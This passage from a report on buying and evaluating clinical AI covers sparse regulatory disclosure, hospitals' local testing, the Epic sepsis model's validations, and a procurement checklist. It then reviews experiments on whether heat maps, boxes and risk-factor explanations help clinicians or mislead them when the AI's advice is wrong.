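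A manufacturer may have run a test that its summary doesn't mention. The FDA may have seen the results in a confidential file, and the manufacturer may share them with a customer who asks. But a hospital can't compare two products from their summaries if both leave out the same facts. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for more basic facts in the summaries of 691 devices. Nearly half of the summaries did not give the study design, more than half omitted the size of the training sample, and 95.5% did not report the patients' demographics.

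Manufacturers must submit clinical evidence to get the CE mark they need to sell a device in the EU, but the public can't see that evidence. Buyers therefore rely heavily on journal articles. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) found at least one article for 66% of 173 CE-marked radiology products by March 2023. An earlier review by van Leeuwen and colleagues had found articles for 36% of 100 products in 2020. Older products account for much of the improvement. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with an article rose from 39% to 81%.

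A single article is a low standard of evidence, and most articles measured how accurately the software performed alone. Only 31% of the products had a study of how using the software affected care, such as whether radiologists made better diagnoses or whether treatment, outcomes or costs changed. Of the 421 articles added since 2020, 45% were independent of the vendor and 16% used data collected prospectively. The count ended before two large studies of AI in breast screening were published.

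*A trustworthy AI reality-check* examined 14 CE-marked radiology products in one of the higher risk classes. The researchers checked each product's public documents for answers to 55 questions about development, testing, ethics and use. A complete answer earned one point and a partial answer half a point. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the possible points, with a median of 29.1%.

Evidence that a product helps patients is rarer still. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of the FDA's AI devices to registered trials, and three of those trials measured outcomes such as death or readmission. Both numbers are probably undercounts, because the researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summary pages and would have missed any that weren't linked there.

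### What hospitals check for themselves

A hospital can compensate for sparse documentation by testing a model on its own patients. The American Hospital Association asks about this testing in its annual survey. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports an analysis, led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota, of the 2023 responses. About 65% of the 2,425 hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Well-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to do both than hospitals that bought from outside developers.

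According to ONC, 71% of hospitals with predictive AI checked all or most of their models for accuracy in 2024, up from 63% a year earlier, and 57% checked all or most for bias, up from 44%. Including hospitals that checked only some models raises the 2024 figures to 82% and 74%. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that fewer hospitals, 58%, continued to monitor their models closely after launch.

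These figures probably overstate how well hospitals test. About half of the hospitals responded, and one person, typically the chief information officer, answered for each. A spot check of 50 patients and a six-month silent trial could both count as an evaluation. Some respondents (21%) did not know whether their hospital had checked for bias.

Hospitals have meanwhile adopted products that are harder to test. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. Most used it to write notes from recorded consultations. A hospital can compare a risk score with later diagnoses, but someone has to read a generated note to find any errors. The study did not report whether hospitals evaluated these tools.

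In 2023 NHS England gave £21 million to 12 regional imaging networks, covering 66 hospital trusts, to buy AI for chest X-rays and CT scans. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) studied ten of the networks as they chose a product, using 51 interviews, 57 observed meetings and training sessions, and 166 documents.

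Each network assembled a panel that included radiologists, radiographers and technical staff. Each panel received four to nine bids, all from suppliers that had already passed a national check on device regulation, data protection and security. Members scored the bids separately and then agreed on a winner. Sixteen suppliers bid across the ten networks, and two of them won all the contracts.

Several members of the panels that scored the bids said the supporting documents were so long, and in places so technical, that they made an informed decision harder and raised the risk of missing something important. Others doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Some networks responded by asking members to score only the criteria in their own field. Every panel had to consider equity, but this rarely changed the choice, and some interviewees called it box-ticking. Few suppliers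 had adapted their bids to local computer systems, and panel members thought a demonstration on those systems would have helped.

The study didn't test whether clearer documents would have led to better choices, but its findings give little support for simply asking vendors to disclose more. The panels needed a few comparable facts about each product, in the same format, and time to consider them. The programme allowed little time. It planned to have contracts in place by November 2023, but the three networks the researchers followed most closely signed theirs between March and September 2024.

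### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model with data from 405,000 patient encounters. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

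In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. At those rates, the model would raise alerts in 180 of every 1,000 stays and catch 23 of the 70 patients with sepsis, so about one alert in eight would be correct.

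In the University of Michigan IHPI article *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the university's researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The timing of onset also differed, which matters because a warning is useful only if it comes early enough.

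Wong and colleagues mention another likely cause, the model's use of antibiotics as an input. An antibiotic order shows that a doctor already suspects an infection, which may help explain why the model did so much worse on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

Results varied widely elsewhere. Tuttle and colleagues cite external validations with AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. In a comparison of nine hospitals, described in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Many patients without sepsis in such hospitals probably also have abnormal blood results and vital signs, which makes them harder to tell apart from patients with sepsis.

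A buyer in 2019 who read only the fact sheet would have expected a fairly good model. The buyer could not have learned from the range of AUCs that the result depended on billing codes, or how many alerts would be false on the hospital's own wards. A careful buyer with a full list of inputs would have seen antibiotics on it and could have asked how the model performed before a doctor had acted.

The hospital could also have tested the model on its own patients. To measure the model's accuracy, the Michigan researchers needed its scores, their own patients' records and a definition of sepsis, but not the weights in Epic's formula. Any customer with enough staff and patients could have found out that the model failed, although secrecy made it harder to work out why.

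Epic released version 2 in 2022. The company reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites, figures for which Wong and colleagues cite a video call with two Epic employees. This time the independent results were as good or better. The AUC at the four health systems ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same patients. At those systems, the new model's correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis.

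Buyers can overestimate how many cases a model catches if the reported results leave some patients out. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and they excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour. At Michigan, this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. The study set its threshold to catch 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all sepsis cases at that hospital.

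Some hospitals also don't see the published evidence, or aren't persuaded by it to change. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model and that more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### How the same alert can be right 47% or 14% of the time

The share of a model's alerts that are correct depends on how common the condition is, as well as on the model's sensitivity and specificity. Buyers often see the last two figures and assume they are enough to show how far to trust an alert. Suppose a sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients in each of two hospitals.

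| | Hospital where 10% have sepsis | Hospital where 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of them) | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without sepsis | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 90 | 98 |
| All alerts | 170 | 114 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 14% |

In general, if p is the share of patients who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

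The same explanation could appear beside an alert in either hospital, and be faithful to the model in both, without showing that nearly half of the alerts are correct in one hospital but only one in seven in the other. A validation table provides that information, and the results from Wong and colleagues show what a useful one looks like. In each row, the threshold is set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

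| Health system | Stays with sepsis | AUC | Specificity | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

The model distinguished patients with sepsis from other patients best at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alerts was correct there than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. A buyer who compared only AUCs would have expected a larger share of alerts to be correct at MetroHealth.

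The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one hospital to the next, but in the table specificity ranged from 83% to 96% at the same sensitivity. A buyer who puts the local rate of sepsis and a vendor's figures into the formula will therefore get only a rough estimate. To get a reliable estimate, the hospital has to run the model on its own patients.

### What to require before signing

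The following list covers the facts a buyer needs to choose a system and the rights it needs to keep the system safe afterwards.

| Requirement | What to ask for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The patients, setting and user, and the decision the output should inform | A model that works on hospital wards may fail in an emergency department |
| Training population | Hospitals, dates, age, sex and ethnicity; all inputs; how the developer defined the disease | Billing codes and antibiotic orders helped to make Epic's first model look better than it was |
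| External and subgroup results | Sensitivity, specificity and share of correct alerts at a stated threshold, for each outside site and each main patient group | An average can hide a hospital or a group for which the model fails |
| Known failures | Cases the model misses or gets wrong, patients excluded from the tests, and past recalls | Staff need to know when to rely on their own judgement |
| Silent local trial | Access to the model's output on the hospital's own patients before anyone acts on it | The right threshold and the number of alerts differ between hospitals |
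| Notice of updates | Advance warning, a version number and new test results | The hospital's own test applies only to the version it tested |
| Incident reports | Prompt notice of serious errors at any customer's site | One hospital may see too few errors to recognise a pattern |
| Audit access | Stored inputs, outputs and version numbers, and freedom to publish the findings | Investigators can't reconstruct a missed case without them |
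| Evidence for explanations | A test in which the intended users judged cases with and without the explanation, including cases where the advice was wrong | An explanation may persuade people to accept bad advice |

External results deserve the most weight in choosing between products. Devices that reached the market without clinical validation were 2.8 times more likely to be recalled, according to research cited in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*. Testing may not be what prevents recalls, since companies that test thoroughly may also build better products, but either explanation is a good reason to buy the tested product. Incident reporting should start on the first day of use. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% were linked to a recall, and nearly half of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

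In a silent trial, the hospital connects the model to its live records but hides the output from staff. The hospital stores every score with the time and model version. Later, clinicians or analysts identify which patients developed the condition, using a definition the hospital chose in advance. They then calculate the share of cases caught and the share of alerts that were correct at several thresholds, for all patients and for the main subgroups. They should repeat the calculation using only scores produced before anyone ordered a culture, a lactate test or antibiotics, because an alert adds little once a doctor already suspects the condition.

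The trial also lets the hospital count how many alerts each nurse would receive and try ways of reducing them. Wong and colleagues, for example, simulated a rule that suppressed repeat alerts for eight hours after the first. Without such a rule, staff may face many alerts. When the researchers counted every score above the threshold, they found that staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 scores to find one that was followed by sepsis within four hours.

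The hospital should run the trial while it can still refuse the product. In the English programme, staff tested the software on stored images and ran it in "shadow mode" after the contracts were signed, as they prepared for launch. A hospital that finds a serious problem at that stage has already committed its money. A better contract would set pass marks, such as a minimum share of alerts that are correct and a maximum number of alerts per shift, and let the hospital withdraw without penalty if the model misses them.

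The last requirement in the table will be the hardest to meet. Salih and colleagues found only 18 devices whose summaries described any method of explanation, usually a saliency map or a highlighted region. Vendors will naturally demonstrate a case in which the model is right and the highlighted area makes sense, so the buyer should ask what users did when the model was wrong. If the vendor hasn't tested this, the hospital should treat the explanation feature as unproven, give it no credit when comparing bids, and ask for a way to switch it off.

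### Voluntary model cards and buying guides

Hospitals can base such a list on the Coalition for Health AI's model card, in which the vendor sets out the intended use and users, the development data, known risks and biases, uses to avoid, maintenance plans, and results for usefulness, fairness and safety. A completed card would contain most of the facts in the first four rows of the table. The vendor must separately agree to a local trial, incident reports and audit access.

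In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the coalition published guidance for hospitals on using AI responsibly. Its seven elements are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. It covers what happens after launch better than the model card does. But a hospital can monitor a product properly only if the vendor provides the necessary data, and this voluntary guidance does not bind vendors.

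The NHS guide for buyers, published in 2020 by the health service's technology unit, NHSX, comes closest to a purchasing checklist. It lists ten questions, including whether the product performs as the manufacturer claims, whether it will work in practice, whether the hospital can maintain it, and whether the contract is sound. Answering them takes expertise that the panels Ramsay and colleagues observed several years later often felt they lacked.

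Neither the guidance's seven elements nor the guide's ten questions include a separate item on whether users have tested the system's explanations. The model card has room for usability results, but the vendor chooses what to report there. A buyer who cares about explanations has to add a requirement for this testing.

A hospital can make a voluntary card binding by attaching it to the contract and having the vendor guarantee that it is accurate and will stay up to date. If the card is false, the hospital has a claim for breach of contract. This matters more in the United States now that federal rules will no longer require health-record vendors to keep their cards.

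### Trade secrets and cost

Vendors object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. The objection has some merit for source code, model weights and details of how a company prepared its training data, since a competitor could copy these. But most items on the list don't require disclosing any of them. For example, a vendor can report how a model performed on women over 80 in six outside hospitals without revealing how the model works.

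The list of inputs and the sources of the training data are harder cases because they may have commercial value, but buyers need them, as Epic's use of antibiotics as an input shows. The usual solution is a confidentiality agreement that lets the hospital's reviewers see the information but not share it. The agreement should not cover the hospital's own test results. If Michigan's researchers had been unable to publish, other hospitals would have had to discover the same weakness one at a time. A vendor might reasonably object that a badly run local test could damage a good product, so the contract could give the vendor time to check the findings and respond before publication, but no power to block it.

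Vendors also complain about the cost of answering questions, and much of that cost comes from answering similar questions in different formats. In England, Ramsay and colleagues found that many trusts could not or would not accept safety and data protection forms unless they followed the trust's own templates, so staff and suppliers had to repeat the work for each trust. A common form would save money for both trusts and suppliers.

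In *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, a Regulatory Review essay written before the American repeal was final, Michael Craige similarly argues that without the federal model cards, each buyer must devise its own checks for every algorithm. Craige, who runs a company called Precoh, would have vendors publish cards in a machine-readable format with a version history, so that hospitals could check them continuously. The essay does not estimate what this would cost or how many hospitals would use it.

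### Hospitals with few staff and few cases

Small hospitals have the least capacity to do any of this. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* identifies gaps in the skills of clinicians and IT staff as a major obstacle. In ONC's survey data, larger hospitals and those in multi-hospital systems were more likely to report local checks. Only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 86% of those in a system.

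More money and staff would not fully solve the problem, because a small hospital also has too few patients to measure a model's performance precisely. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* found that limited data weakened the evaluation of predictive models in rural care. The hospital in the earlier example had 20 sepsis cases among 1,000 patients. If a model catches 16 of the 20, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%, so the hospital can't tell whether the model is excellent or poor. With 200 cases, the interval would narrow to between 74% and 85%, but at the same rate of sepsis the hospital would need 10,000 patients to have that many.

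A small hospital can still learn from a short silent trial. It can count the alerts within weeks, without waiting for diagnoses, and find out whether its staff could handle them. It can also catch gross faults, such as a laboratory feed that sends results in the wrong units. It has to rely on tests elsewhere to judge accuracy, so it should buy only products with published results from hospitals with similar patients.

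Hospitals can also pool their work. The English networks chose products for many trusts at once and shared specifications and advice with one another. However, every trust in a network had to take the same product and still had to connect it to its own systems. Small hospitals that combined the results of their silent trials could reach 200 cases far sooner than any one of them alone, if they used the same model version and the same definition of the disease. They should also report results for each site, because a pooled average could hide a hospital where the model fails.

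### When the supplier changes the model

The model a hospital uses may later differ from the one it tested. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* describes how FDA guidance from 2024 lets manufacturers specify changes to an AI device in advance and then make them without a new submission. Patients can benefit from improvements sooner, but the FDA's agreement to a plan does not show how the updated model will perform on a particular hospital's patients.

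Epic's second sepsis model was more accurate than the first at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, but a score of 30 does not mean the same thing in both versions. A hospital that kept its old threshold after the upgrade could have missed more cases or given its nurses too many alerts.

After the four systems switched to the new model, they kept the old one running silently so that the two could be compared on the same patients. Other buyers could do the same. A contract could instead require the new version to run silently beside the old one until the hospital has checked it and set a new threshold. The hospital should also be able to return to the previous version if the new one performs worse. An urgent correction to a dangerous fault would need an exception, with immediate notice and a check afterwards.

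Richwine and colleagues report that 85% of hospitals using generative AI in 2025 got at least some of it from third-party developers. Such a developer may rent its language model from another company, and a change to that model can alter the product's advice even if the developer hasn't changed its own software. The contract should therefore name the underlying model and version, and require notice and new test results when either changes.

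## Experiments with heat maps, risk factors and similar cases

Researchers have already tested heat maps, lists of risk factors and similar past cases in the way that a buyer should ask a vendor to test them. Nearly all of these experiments are vignette studies.

### The comparison that isolates the explanation

In the most informative design, researchers give every clinician the same advice and randomly choose who also sees an explanation. They then compare the two groups separately for cases where the advice was right and cases where it was wrong.

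An explanation that just makes clinicians agree with the AI more often may leave their average accuracy unchanged, because gains when the advice is right can offset losses when it is wrong. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, found no significant difference in overall accuracy between four versions of a chest X-ray assistant. But when the advice was wrong, doctors and medical students did worse with written explanations than with heat maps.

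Many studies compare clinicians who use AI with explanations to clinicians who have no AI, so they can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, then 87.7% with a model's prediction, and then 88.5% with a heat map as well. A vendor who reported only the first and last figures could claim that explainable AI added six percentage points. But 5.2 of those points came with the prediction alone, and the other 0.8 may have been chance.

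The neurosurgeons all saw the three versions in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the later scores. Kayser and colleagues dealt with this by randomizing the order for each participant.

Even a well-run comparison does not show whether clinicians respond to the content of an explanation or just to its presence. Researchers can test this by substituting a bad explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, the researchers scrambled the list of contributing factors in ten cases without telling the doctors choosing the insulin doses. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, cite an experiment outside medicine in which an explanation moved people further towards a model's answer, and a poor explanation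 moved them as far as a good one.

### How far wrong advice misleads clinicians

An explanation can protect clinicians from wrong advice only if they would otherwise follow it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how often radiologists follow wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to give each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

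| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so this gap combines the help readers got from right suggestions with the damage done by wrong ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the figures can't be applied to routine screening, because the AI was simulated, its error rate was far above that of systems in use, and the readings had no consequences. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice impaired physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

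*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* also found differences by experience. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) with and without AI marks on the scan. Some marks were false alarms. On scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings.

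Clinicians can also be too easily reassured when the software finds nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS readers interpreted 60 breast examinations with and without AI. Their median sensitivity for the cancers that the AI missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers' gaze was also briefer and settled on fewer points in those cases. The study was small, and its test set had unusually many AI errors, but it shows a limit of heat maps and boxes, which usually mark nothing when the system has found nothing.

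### Heat maps that exposed a biased model

The strongest test of whether clinicians use explanations to catch errors is one where the explanation makes the error visible. Jabbour and colleagues ran such a test with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read up to nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

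Clinicians saw two of the cases without AI, to establish a baseline, and six with a model's predictions. Three of those six used an ordinary model, and three used a model with a systematic bias. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map with each prediction. The accuracy figures below are calculated from the baseline and the published changes, most of which Healthcare Dive also reports.

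| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The biased model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who understood such a map had good reason to ignore the prediction. Yet the maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, and this gain was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, −2.7 to 7.2 points). The maps may have helped more than the average suggests, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave about a third of the loss.

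The researchers suggested several reasons for this result. Nearly 67% of participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased, so they may not have looked for signs of bias. They may also have needed practice with heat maps, or an explanation in words, because a map can highlight a bone but leaves the reader to guess that the model is responding to bone density. These reasons are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

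The result does not seem limited to heat maps. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment with a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations also failed to protect doctors from deliberately poor recommendations.

### Boxes and similar cases on chest X-rays

A box drawn around an abnormality on an X-ray can help non-specialists diagnose it. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) analysed the diagnoses of 222 physicians, who received advice with or without such marks. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 points among internal and emergency medicine physicians. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not significant, though the marks seemed to help them considerably on one hard case.

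All of the advice in this experiment was correct, so marks that simply persuaded people to agree would have produced the same gain. The study therefore can't show whether the marks helped people judge when to rely on the advice.

Prinster and colleagues gave each of 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, correct advice on six X-rays and incorrect advice on two. For roughly half of the physicians, a box marked the part of the X-ray that the advice was based on. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's own.

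When the advice was right, physicians reached the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% of the time with example images. When it was wrong, they did so 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. With either kind of explanation, physicians were still misled in about three-quarters of the cases with wrong advice. Because every physician saw one kind or the other, the study can't show whether either was better than advice without an explanation.

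The boxes helped radiologists only when the AI displayed low confidence, and other physicians only when it displayed high confidence. The boxes were also drawn more tightly when the displayed confidence was high, so the effect of the displayed confidence is hard to separate from the effect of the tightness of the boxes. Three expert radiologists had made all the boxes and chosen all the examples to imitate a good system, so the coarse maps that real software produces may be less useful.

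### Risk factors beside a recommended dose

Much of clinical care involves choosing a treatment when there may be no agreed right answer. Nagendran and colleagues tested explanations on one such choice, the doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Eighty-six intensive care doctors each prescribed for 16 patients on a computer. For each patient, they saw the data either alone or with the doses other doctors had chosen, a dose suggested by an AI system, or the AI's dose and a list of the factors that had most influenced it.

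The AI's suggestion changed what doctors prescribed, but adding a list of factors to explain it did not measurably increase the effect. Compared with what doctors chose without help, the average fluid dose shifted by 90 ml an hour when they saw the suggestion alone and by 85 ml an hour when they also saw the list. For vasopressors, the shift was the same with and without the list.

The list did not make doctors more compliant, but the study measured only how far the doses moved, not whether the changes would help the patient. The list may have led some doctors to accept good suggestions and others to reject bad ones, without changing the average. Several doctors said that the listed factors did not seem physiologically plausible, which may have led them to disregard the list. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that doctors may already have trusted the suggestion alone as much as they ever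 would.

Doctors can sometimes correct poor AI advice even when they are given little explanation for it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients and found that its recommendations were worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions to make with its help. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas always following the system would have led them to it only 31.8% of the time.

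Other physicians in the experiment received less prescriptive advice, which left more of the reasoning to them, and chose the best treatment only 42.9% of the time. These intensive care specialists were much harder to mislead than the radiologists in the mammogram study, possibly because they treat sepsis every day, and a doctor who has a plan in mind can tell when a recommended dose is badly wrong.

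### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

If heat maps fail because they don't show what a model detected, naming the features that specialists already use may help. A group led from the German Cancer Research Center built a system that does this for melanoma. They trained it on explanations written by dermatologists, so that it names the visible features behind its diagnosis and marks where they are.

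*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) found in its first experiment that dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses, and trusted the system more, with dermatologist-like explanations than with AI that gave none. Another melanoma study, *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, cites this result from 116 clinicians as encouragement to use such systems in care.

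In a second experiment, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images. Their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 79.9% with AI support alone and 82.7% when the AI also gave explanations, a statistically significant gain.

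This is among the best results for explanations used by specialists, but the gain of 2.8 points is modest, equal to less than half an image per dermatologist. The dermatologists also saw the same 16 images both times, and the explanations always came the second time. Some of the gain may have come from looking at a difficult mole twice, and ruling this out would have required a group that looked twice without explanations.

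The effect also varied widely around the average. Thirty-four of the dermatologists did better with the explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

### When more detail made diagnosis worse

In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians worked first without AI and then with four versions of a system that was about 81% accurate. The first version gave only a diagnosis. The second added a probability for each of the three answers, the third also outlined the tumour, and the fourth also marked areas of high and low confidence within that outline.

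Accuracy was about 74% both with the plain diagnosis and with probabilities. It fell to about 66% with the outline and 67% with the fullest version, which clinicians also found harder to understand and slower to use. Trust did not differ significantly between versions.

Readers did better with each of the four versions than unaided. If Rezaeian and colleagues had compared unaided reading with only the fullest version, the explanation would have appeared to help.

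Everyone saw the most detailed versions last, when they may have been tired, which weakens the result. The outline also may not have shown what determined the diagnosis, because one neural network drew it and another classified the image.

### Why an average can mislead a hospital

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, examined how individuals differ. Nine sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, and one trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from images alone. They assessed 65 images without help, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation as well. The explanation showed parts of earlier scans that the model had identified as similar, for example from a fetus known to be 30 weeks old.

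Seeing the model's estimate cut participants' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding the explanation lowered it to 14.3 days, not a significant change. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better to copy its estimate.

Explanations made some participants agree with the model more often and others less often. One participant's agreement rose from 49% of images to 98% after seeing explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with the model every time in both stages. The researchers tested whether age, experience, attitude to AI or other factors predicted who would benefit, and found none that did.

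The researchers also measured appropriate reliance directly, by checking whether the model or the participant's own first estimate was closer to the truth. Participants relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of estimates without explanations and 69.2% with them, but the difference was again not significant. Participants nevertheless became slightly more confident in their answers. Their trust in the model did not rise, and by the end of the study they were less comfortable with the idea of using such software at work.

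If this variation is typical, a hospital can't assume that an explanation that helped ten volunteers elsewhere will help its own clinicians. It might do better to let each clinician switch the explanation on or off, although clinicians don't always know whether it is helping them.

### Seconds per case

Explanations take time to read. Three of the experiments timed the same task with plain advice and with explained advice.

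| Study | Task | Plain advice | Explained advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayser and colleagues | Judging a finding on a chest X-ray | 36.0 seconds | 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text, 43.1 with both |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Estimating the age of a fetus | 17.2 seconds | 19.6 (not significant) |
| Nagendran and colleagues | Choosing two drug doses | 79 seconds | 83 (not significant) |

The slowest version of the X-ray assistant added about seven seconds to each image, or 12 minutes for every hundred, without improving overall accuracy. A radiology department might accept the delay if the extra time went into catching errors. The added time also depends on the form of the explanation. In the experiment by Prinster and colleagues, physicians spent less time considering advice with boxes than advice with example images. They may have saved some of that time by checking less, since they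 were also quicker to accept wrong advice when it came with boxes.

Explanations probably slow doctors down more in a clinic than laboratory timings suggest, because a doctor may have to open another window or interrupt a conversation with the patient. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines how explanations affect eye doctors' efficiency and accuracy, and how well the explanations fit into diagnosis and treatment.

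### What clinicians prefer and how they perform

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. They gave the highest ratings to a box on the image combined with a written report. Across all the kinds of explanation, 50% of the participants trusted the false diagnoses included in the survey.

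Kayser and colleagues compared preference with performance more directly. In their study, 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays, 20 with each of four versions of the assistant. The advice was wrong 30% of the time. Participants then ranked the versions. Written explanations came first, with an average rank of 1.85, and heat maps came last at 3.11, slightly behind no explanation. Participants also thought the version with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the version with text, although the same model produced the advice in both.

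Yet when the advice was wrong, participants were about six points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps, and about seven points less accurate than with text and a heat map together. They liked text best, even though it did the least to protect them from errors. A hospital that chose between these products by asking its staff would probably have picked the text.

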